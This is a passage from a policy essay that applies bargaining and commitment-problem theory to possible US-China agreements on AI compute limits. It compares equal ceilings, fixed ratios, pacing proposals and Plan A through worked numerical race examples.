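Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in relative strength can break a deal. Bargaining breaks down when strength shifts from one round to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting.

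In these models, the rising side does not want to fight because peace gives it time to grow. A follower that expects to catch up should therefore sign an agreement and wait. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weaker and rising when they went to war in the Second World War, so the prediction is not reliable.

### The race example in two periods

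In the earlier example, the leader had an 80% chance of winning a race, and racing caused a catastrophe with probability *q*. Suppose there are two periods, and by the second the follower has caught up, so each side has a 50% chance of winning. In each period, the two sides can divide a deal worth 1 or race. The table shows which shares the leader could get without either side preferring to race.

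| Probability of catastrophe | Leader's share now | Leader's share later | Splits that work in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 to 84 | 40 to 60 | None |
| 0.3 | 56 to 86 | 35 to 65 | 56 to 65 |
| 0.4 | 48 to 88 | 30 to 70 | 48 to 70 |
| 0.6 | 32 to 92 | 20 to 80 | 32 to 80 |

When *q* is 0.4, an equal split works in both periods, and so does 68 to 32, the Nash solution for the first period. The 68 to 32 split would become harder to sustain, though, because the follower's 32 would be only slightly more than the 30 it could expect from racing. When *q* is 0.2, no constant split works, because the leader insists on at least 64 now and the follower will later let it have no more than 60.

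Each range is *q* wide, and the follower's progress moves the range down by 0.3 × (1 − *q*), so the ranges overlap only if *q* is at least about 0.23. This is a small example of Powell's comparison. At *q* = 0.4, the shift is 0.18, which is less than the 0.4 saved by avoiding a race. At *q* = 0.2, the shift is 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 saved. A greater shared danger therefore makes a formula more durable, as well as more equal.

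At *q* = 0.2 the two sides could still agree on a split that changes over time, such as 74 to 26 now and 50 to 50 later, each in the middle of its range.

Strength could also shift toward the leader. If its chance rose from 80% to 95%, then at *q* = 0.4 it would insist on at least 57 in the second period, so a 50 to 50 deal it had willingly signed would now be worse for it than racing. At *q* = 0.2, only splits that gave the leader between 76 and 84 would work in both periods. A follower in this position might even consider pre-emptive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of such a war before one state develops superintelligence.

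The example assumes that both sides know *q*, agree on each other's chances and know when those chances will change. It also assumes that strength changes in the same way whether or not they sign, that they can divide the value as freely as money, and that neither is cautious. Finally, it assumes that a race in the first period settles only that period. This is probably the least realistic assumption, since many people want to win an AI race because they think the winner will stay ahead.

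### If one race settles everything

In Powell's model of a shift in power, the winner of a single fight takes everything from then on. If the same holds for the race at *q* = 0.2, the leader can expect 64% of all present and future value by racing now. The follower can offer the leader all of the first year's value. But from the second year, the follower has caught up and can expect 40% from racing, so it cannot credibly promise the leader more than 60%. If both sides value each year's benefits at more than 90% of the previous year's, the leader does better by racing. No schedule of shares can change this, because the follower would later abandon any schedule generous enough to satisfy the leader. At *q* = 0.4, a deal is possible however patient the two sides are.

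A slower change makes a deal easier. Suppose both governments discount the future at 5% a year, *q* is still 0.2, and the leader's chance falls to 50% in equal yearly steps. If this takes one or two years, the leader will race. If it takes three, a deal is just possible, but the leader needs nearly 90% of the value for those three years and 60% afterwards. If it takes six, about 75% for those six years is enough. So an American government's willingness to sign could depend on how quickly it expects China to catch up, as well as whether it does.

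### Forecasts of American and Chinese strength

Forecasters disagree about whether the American lead will grow or shrink. *2028*, published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes both possibilities. It put the American lead in AI models at several months or more. If Washington closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, the United States might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Otherwise, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and looser controls could help Chinese developers stay within a few months of the United States in 2028.

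Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and was arguing for these controls, so it had an interest in describing them as effective. The 12 to 24 months also depended on policies that the US government had not adopted at the time, though the November restrictions on chips that Chinese firms rent abroad addressed one of the gaps. Anthropic thinks the prospects for working with China on safety are best when the American lead is large. That may be true of talks about testing methods, but in a negotiation over limits, a larger lead would raise the smallest share the United States would accept.

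The evidence on chips mostly suggests that America's advantage will last. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, close to McGuire's figure. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory shortage should ease by 2030, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to still be three to four years behind Nvidia's.

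SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about die production. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast because the memory shortage would still limit the number of finished chips, but it suggests that China's output could rise quickly if its memory makers overcame the shortage.

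Huawei's own announcements are mixed. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company moved up the release of its next chip for training AI models by nine months. But it cut the number of chips it planned to link in one system from 15,488 to 4,096. SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026) ("China's Nvidia? Huawei says its AI chip will arrive early, but experts pour cold water on it") reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, admitted the company could barely meet demand within China.

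Sales figures are easier to misread, because Chinese chipmakers can gain market share simply because imports fall, which would not give China more compute. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Analysts also expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of China's market, as Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports.

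A large lead in compute can also produce only a small lead in AI. Chinese developers have about a tenth of America's compute but have kept their models within months of the frontier. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, their evasion of the controls and their copying of American models, and expects the gap to widen if the evasion and copying stop. It adds that a country with more compute can run more experiments and discover better methods, so its advantage grows.

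The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes much of this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He doubts that the next two years will decide the contest, because militaries and economies took decades to adopt earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead in 2028 will matter less. The chip controls might also push China to build an independent industry that such controls could no longer restrain. Ding does not think China will soon overtake the United States, and has argued that it adopts new technologies more slowly. His historical cases are weaker evidence if AI speeds up its own development, which electricity could not do. He admits this could make AI different, but still expects organisations to adapt slowly.

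*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI together, argues that China might not fall behind, and that its leaders might not believe it if it did. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity production, industrial robots and many other industries. A government confident in its country's rise would be slow to accept an invasive agreement to avoid a defeat it did not expect. One of the scenario's authors replied that this would weaken China's reasons to want a deal but strengthen America's, because the side that is falling behind has more to gain from one.

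### When both sides expect to win

That reply works if the two governments agree about who is falling behind. If each thinks the other is, there may be no deal both would sign. Fearon gives the example of two states that could divide $100 or fight over it, at a cost of $20 each. If both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting and won't accept less, but they have only $100 to share.

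In the race example, suppose the United States believes it has a 90% chance of winning and China believes its own chance is 50%. At *q* = 0.2, the United States wants at least 72 and China wants at least 40, which adds up to 112, more than the 100 available. At *q* = 0.4, their minimums are 54 and 30, so both would accept any split that gives the United States between 54 and 70. They can therefore be more optimistic about winning and still reach a deal if they see more danger in racing.

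Two governments could in principle correct their forecasts by comparing what they know, but Fearon explains why they often don't. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated a 50% chance of victory if Japan attacked immediately. Japan knew much more about its own army than Russia did, and had better intelligence about Russia's. But Russia would not have believed a Japanese boast, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

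China would face the same difficulty if it had more compute than the Americans thought. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China, according to Anthropic. If Chinese negotiators proved that they had such chips, they would strengthen their claim to a higher limit but help Washington close the route by which the chips arrived. American developers have similar reasons not to reveal what their unreleased models can do.

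Hard bargaining may not correct the forecasts either. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took unexpected resistance as a sign that their rival was stronger than they had thought, and so lowered their estimate of their chances of winning a war. They were much more likely to revise their view of how determined the rival was.

The two governments could also agree about their current relative strength but disagree about how it will change. Suppose both think the United States would have an 80% chance of winning today, but the United States expects this to rise to 90% while China expects it to fall to 50%. At *q* = 0.2, they could agree for now on any split that gives the United States between 64 and 84. For the later period, the United States would want at least 72, but China would leave it no more than 60, so they could sign a short agreement but not a long one.

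### Review dates, schedules and high ceilings

The table compares four agreements at *q* = 0.2 in two cases, one where the follower catches up and one where the leader keeps its 80% chance. As before, each race determines the outcome only for its own period.

| Agreement | If the follower catches up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Constant split of 74 to 26 | The follower leaves | The deal holds |
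| 74 to 26 now, then new talks at a review date | The leader can get 40 to 60 | The leader can get 64 to 84 |
| 74 to 26 now, 50 to 50 later | The deal holds | The leader leaves |
| High equal ceiling on compute | Both reach the ceiling | The leader keeps its advantage |

A review date means the parties do not have to agree on a forecast, and it may also help them reach a first agreement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two states choosing between two deals, each holding out for the one it prefers. The longer a deal will last, the more each side gains by getting its preferred version, so the longer it is willing to wait. In one of Fearon's examples, leaders who discount the future at 10% a year agree within a year 63% of the time. The same formula gives 39% for a discount rate of 5%. Fearon warns that theory gives no clear answer when the parties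 can also split the difference. But he found similar behaviour in trade negotiations, where governments bargained hard over terms they expected to bind them.

The disadvantage is that the follower could spend the first term preparing to expand, so the leader might ask for more at the start or refuse to sign. If one race settles everything, the leader only learns from a review date when the follower will be able to demand more. The parties would also need a procedure for settling disagreements at the review. The critique of the AI 2040 scenario objects that the scenario leaves disputes about dangerous research to bargaining and threats between two presidents, and that governments would hesitate to sign on those terms.

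A ratio that narrows on a schedule, as under contraction and convergence, settles the later terms in advance. If the forecast behind the schedule is right, neither side has a reason to leave, because each gets at least what it could expect from racing. Small steps are safer than large ones. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which one state keeps giving up territory that makes its rival stronger. The two never fight if each concession changes their relative strength only slightly, but they may fight if one concession, such as a mountain pass, changes it a great deal. Compute could cause a similarly large change if a certain amount of it suddenly allowed a country to automate AI research.

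A schedule fails if the forecast is wrong. The parties could instead tie each step to something they can observe, such as how many chips each country can make. But that would reward the follower for building factories, and analysts already disagree widely about Huawei's capacity. Alternatively, the follower could accept a limit on its factories. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own growth in strength if this removes its rival's reason to attack. China would be giving up its best protection against American export controls, so it would probably want those controls relaxed in return.

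A high equal ceiling is the only one of these remedies that lets the two sides sign a lasting formula while disagreeing about the future. The United States could accept it expecting China never to reach the limit, and China could accept it expecting to get there within a few years, so each would think it had the better deal. The formula also keeps the advantages of 1 to 1 as a focal point, and the two sides don't have to renegotiate it when their relative strength changes.

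But the two sides would continue their dangerous race until the leader reached the ceiling. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 200 units, the follower then needed more than five years to catch up. During that time the agreement would stop the leader from responding as its advantage shrank. The leader would gain most by breaking out early, while it was still far ahead. A higher ceiling would postpone that temptation, but the two sides would also race for even longer before the agreement restrained either of them.

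## The formulas in current AI proposals

The best-known proposals for slowing AI don't offer the United States and China a choice between equal and proportional limits on compute. Their designers mainly wanted to make AI safer and give inspectors something they could check. But a rule that binds both countries also changes their relative strength, so every proposal contains a formula, even if nobody chose it for that effect.

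### One training limit for everyone

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come closest to an equal ceiling in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want governments to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can do it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft would set the same thresholds for every country. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

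The draft limits the size of one training run, not a country's total stock of compute, and both countries can already go far beyond the limit. If each H100 (an Nvidia chip, older than the H200) performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow. In the example where the leader has 90 units and the follower has 10, the limit is like an equal ceiling below 10, so both would have to cut back, the leader by more.

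The two countries would still have unequal numbers of chips. Governments would find the existing chips, track new ones and allow no group larger than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But owners could keep running the AI models they already had. With nine times as many chips, the leader could run roughly nine times as many copies of a given model.

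Scher and colleagues nevertheless include the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. American developers might be months ahead in training the most capable models, but that lead is worth much less if nobody is allowed to train better ones.

A single threshold for everyone stands out, and a power of ten is easier to defend than 3 × 10²⁴. The level itself is easier to dispute. The European Union's 2024 AI Act used 10²⁵ to identify models that might pose systemic risks, so a negotiator who wanted a higher limit could cite it as a precedent. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training compute would be dangerous, and they would let the parties change the thresholds. The parties would probably need to, because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with the same compute.

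The underlying fairness principle is equality of states. The United States and China would also be the first two members of the council that governs the agreement. A Chinese government that wanted recognition as an equal power would get it at signing, whereas under a high equal ceiling on chips it might need years to reach parity.

It is harder to see why the United States would sign. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. But in the race example, if the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect 0.72 from racing and only 0.5 from an equal split, so it would refuse the split. It would accept equal shares only if the risk were at least 37.5%.

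That calculation counts a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race, but Scher and colleagues clearly think extinction would be much worse. If the leader values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −2.2, then at a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.5 to it, the same as an equal split. Most people would presumably put extinction well below −2.2. So the disagreement is probably more about whether racing carries a risk as high as 10% than about how bad extinction would be. An official who thinks the risk is 1% would accept an equal split only if they valued a catastrophe at about −29 or lower.

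### Equal knowledge and unequal chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, uses a different division. The United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies make all their AI research public, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the most advanced developers. Chinese companies would therefore get close to the frontier much sooner than they could expect to in a race they were losing.

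Chips are a separate matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, discussed them in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. "We're not giving up our compute lead," he said. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, which he called a serious concession to China, and in return would lock in "a bit of a compute advantage". He left the exact terms to "horse trading" and said his team had no strong opinion about where it should end.

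Plan A combines equality in knowledge with an unspecified ratio in compute that favours the leader. Like the missile agreement of 1972, it lets one side have more of one thing because the other has more of something else. The requirement to publish all research is the more conspicuous half of the plan because it is a simple rule, like "no gas", and any secret training method would plainly break it. "A bit of" an advantage in compute could mean 3 to 2 or 9 to 1, and the two governments would have to agree on a number in that range.

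Later in the scenario, nations hold economic growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade scheme for compute. Governments must divide up the permits to start such a scheme, so they would again have to choose a formula. If every country's permits doubled each year, for example, stocks of 90 and 10 could become 180 and 20. The ratio would stay at 9 to 1 while the gap between the two countries grew from 80 units to 160, and trading could widen it further.

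Plan A is also designed to preserve each side's fallback. If the deal broke down, the two countries would destroy the chips they had installed since signing it. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or they could build the new data centres in third countries, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking American or Chinese territory.

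This is a clever answer to part of the commitment problem. A follower that had grown from 10 units of compute to 50 under the deal could not use the extra 40 in a new race, so it would gain less by threatening to leave. But nobody can destroy published research. Suppose the leader's 80% chance of winning depends partly on its better algorithms, and publishing them lowers that chance to 65%. If the risk of catastrophe is 40%, the leader's fallback drops from 48 to 39 and the follower's rises from 12 to 21. With racing as the disagreement point, the Nash solution moves from a 68–32 split in the leader's favor to 59–41. The leader would have to consider this before signing, because it could not take its algorithms back if the follower later asked for more compute.

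Destroying chips might also hurt the two countries unequally. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critique's author suggests that China could deliberately trigger the destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. The leader's larger stock would then be a weakness. One of the scenario's authors responded to the critique's complaints about missing procedures by inviting better ideas, and argued that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but the response does not explain how the leader could protect itself against a rival with less to lose.

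According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would first declare its compute, then all would stop new training runs, and then they would negotiate at length. Because training would stop before the negotiation, racing would become an outside option, as it does with any pause during talks, and this would help the follower.

### Does what attracts Beijing repel Washington?

The most direct objection to Plan A concerns this division of gains. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that both governments would want to keep. China would want access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Better inspections would not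 help, because the disagreement is over how the gains are divided.

Friedman is right about inspections, but his argument does not rule out an acceptable deal. Whenever two sides divide something, terms that please one will disappoint the other. They can still agree if there is a bargaining range, as in the earlier example, where the two sides disagreed about every split but both preferred 26 of them to racing. To show that Plan A is impossible, Friedman would need evidence about the least each government would accept.

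Kokotajlo in effect answered this in his interview, saying that negotiators could add and remove terms until both sides were content, and that anyone who found the published version too generous to China could propose a harsher one. This works only if there is a bargaining range, and he did not show that there is one either. He did offer reasons for Americans to want a deal even if they doubt that AI could escape human control. A race might end with one company or politician in command of the United States, or with a war started by frightened rivals. In the race example, this means arguing that *q* is higher than Washington thinks.

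Friedman's second argument is harder to answer with concessions. Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under an international arrangement that exposes sensitive research and restricts their military. Such a government would see transparency as a drawback, and a share in American algorithms might not make up for it. An equal ceiling on chips would require less openness than Plan A, although inspectors would still have to count the chips.

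Plan A proposes a deal that its authors think is unlikely to happen. 80,000 Hours gives their estimates as 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Friedman quotes 3% to 15% and adds that they see roughly a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman would start with much smaller steps that don't require a ratio, including crisis hotlines, access to declared civilian data centres, and some relief from export controls if China met certain conditions.

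### Equal delays and equal percentages

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposed three steps to slow AI. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and those countries would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated strategy could provide that time without sacrificing America's lead.

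In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also suggests a law under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help improve the next one. He opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

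The same waiting period in both countries would be a kind of equal limit, but it would preserve a lead much as equal percentage cuts do. If American developers are eight months ahead and both sides wait 90 days at each step, the Americans stay about eight months ahead. The export controls would also keep limiting China's compute. Combining the waiting period with these controls is close to grandfathering, with the United States alone setting the part that applies to chips.

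China might still do better under such a deal than in a race. Suppose the controls give the United States a 90% chance of winning. With a 40% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 54 to the United States and 6 to China. If joint pacing halves the risk and changes nothing else, these values rise to 72 and 8. Both sides gain, but the United States gains nine times as much. If China refused the deal, it would still get only 6, because the United States can impose the controls anyway.

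This calculation depends on American developers racing if China refuses. If they slow down regardless, China can decline to join and use the time to catch up. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, notes that Amodei called this possibility the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, he said in December that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that it would last.

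Lifland (2026), who co-wrote Plan A, replied to the second essay a day after it came out. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* argues that a domestic slowdown is not enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland proposes that the United States pause its AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate either Plan A or the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland thinks American developers should resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

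A pause on these terms gives China some reason to negotiate, because it ends if China refuses. It would still weaken the American position during the talks, because the United States, as the leader, would give up part of what it gets while there is no deal, and China would give up nothing. China could prolong the talks for as long as possible and avoid appearing determined to race. A deadline would limit this, but only if the United States were willing to enforce it.

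The AI Futures Project also favours limits on how much compute companies use for research. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a rule that 80% of compute must be used to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Kokotajlo would have the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If both countries adopted the 20% limit, a leader with 90 units of compute could use 18 for research and a follower with 10 could use 2.

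This may be the easiest unequal formula to present as an equal one. Both countries would follow the same percentage, and neither would have to sign a document with an explicit 9 to 1 ratio. They would not have to agree on national totals first, although inspectors would need to know the total in each data centre to check the percentage. China would understand the effect, as governments did when they compared percentages at Kyoto, but its negotiators might find the rule easier to defend at home than an explicit ratio. They could also ask for something else in return.

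American arguments for pacing often take the US-China compute ratio for granted. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI improves, more compute means more AI researchers, more experiments at once and more AI workers in the economy. On this view, the United States can give up some of its research lead if it keeps its chips. By the same argument, it would lose much more under an equal ceiling, which would remove the advantage that was supposed to make pacing acceptable.

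Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. If five American companies each held 18 of the leader's 90 units and China put its 10 into one project, the largest American developer would have less than twice as much compute as its Chinese rival, although the ratio of national totals would be 9 to 1. The follower might cite the larger ratio when it asked for a higher limit, and the leader might cite the smaller one.

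### A ratio that nobody negotiated

American law has already included one numerical ratio. The January 2026 rule let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers. Half is a very conspicuous fraction, but China did not agree to it and had no say in what the rule counted. The rule's principle is priority for American buyers, which would be an odd basis for an agreement with China.

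The rule limits new purchases rather than existing stocks, so it could either narrow or widen the gap. Suppose the leader starts with 90 units and the follower with 10. American customers buy H200s that provide another 40 units, and Chinese customers buy their maximum of 20. The ratio falls from 9 to 1 to about 4 to 1. But American companies can also buy newer chips that the rule does not let China have. If they add 200 units of those, the national totals, which are what matter for a national cap, become 330 and 30, a ratio of 11 to 1. The Chinese allowance would also shrink if American companies bought newer models instead of H200s.

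Either government could make the ratio irrelevant without breaking the rule. The United States could change it at any time, and China could decline to buy. Bessent's remark about scarce orders suggests that China has largely done so. Smuggled chips do not count towards the half. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power.

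It is unclear whether the January rule remained in force through the autumn. The Commerce Department has tightened its controls since then, and Congress is considering further legislation. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues wrote of American chip policy that "the status quo is not coming back". If the rule is still in force, it may restrict very few sales. China would have reason to ask for something firmer than a licence before accepting a lower limit in exchange for American chips.

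### A gift to China or a way to contain it

On 16 September, two articles condemned Amodei's first essay for opposite reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump against a slowdown. Qi, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported Chinese experts' view that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance.

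Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, said that a leader struggling to stay ahead will want its rivals to slow down, but expected that no company would slow down itself. Li Yong, a senior research fellow at the China Association of International Trade, thought that technology companies were using the danger of runaway AI as a face-saving excuse because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

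The charge about containment is partly fair. Amodei openly wants to keep the American lead, and he asked Washington to strengthen chip controls and stop Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models. Ma's prediction looks less accurate, because Anthropic has since committed to try a 14-day waiting period and to delay a training run by six weeks. But these are small steps. Lifland estimates that delaying the run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would put off full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

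The Chinese government was more careful than the experts. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, neither accepted nor rejected a limit when he responded to talk of a slowdown. He called for the "open and inclusive development of AI" and criticised fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition.

China's official position on equality is older and clearer. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, holds that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries. A Chinese negotiator could easily use this text to argue for an equal ceiling and against any ratio based on existing compute. The text would be harder to use in support of limits proportional to population, since it says that size should not matter. It also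 does not say that countries should end up with equal amounts of AI, so a government could claim an equal right to develop it and still reject every ceiling, including an equal one.

Many Americans explain China's interest in limits by its weakness. *AI 2040* partly relies on this explanation, since it expects China to want a deal once it sees the danger of falling behind. Others draw the opposite policy from the same premise. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Chinese Communist Party "knows where it is behind" and was mobilising vast resources to catch up, and he recommended keeping as large a lead as possible. If China will agree to limits only because it is losing, an American who expects to win can conclude that the US need not offer any.

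Each side can therefore treat the other's support for a limit as a sign that the limit would hurt its own side. That support is weaker evidence than it seems, because a follower that fears defeat and a leader that fears catastrophe could both gain from the same agreement, and the follower's motives don't change what the leader would get. But the suspicion does affect who can usefully propose a formula. An equal ceiling would look more like a Chinese attempt to catch up if Beijing proposed it, and a freeze would look more like containment if Washington did. A mediator like the one in Schelling's puzzle would have the advantage of belonging to neither side.

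### What each government has turned down

American officials have rejected some results more clearly than any formula. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Bessent said that laboratories should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead. In June, Feith (2026) had told the Senate Banking Committee that the Trump administration rightly recognised that America must win the race. These statements strongly suggest that the United States would reject any agreement that let China catch up soon, but they leave open whether the administration would accept an equal ceiling so high that China might never reach it.

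There is less public evidence on China. The Chinese government objects to export controls, and so to the ratio they produce. But there is no public sign that anyone has offered China that ratio in an agreement, with compensation or an end date.

| Formula | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to advanced training | Johnson rejects a moratorium | No clear answer to calls for a slowdown |
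| Low equal ceiling on compute | No public offer, but it conflicts with the aim of staying ahead | No public offer, though it fits the claim to equal rights |
| High equal ceiling on compute | No public offer | No public offer |
| Freeze, or a fixed ratio near 9 to 1 | Some officials and analysts want such a ratio through export controls | Objects to the controls, but has had no public offer of a deal |
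| Same percentage of compute for research | A proposal from the AI Futures Project, with no official answer | No public offer |
| H200 purchases at half the American level | Issued as a rule in January 2026 | No agreement, and apparently few orders |

The published agenda goes no further than this, though private talks may have. Even some supporters of pacing would set shared rules before limits. IFP, for example, recommended in August that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Verification would be useful under every formula in the table, so the two governments could work on it without first revealing which formula they would accept.
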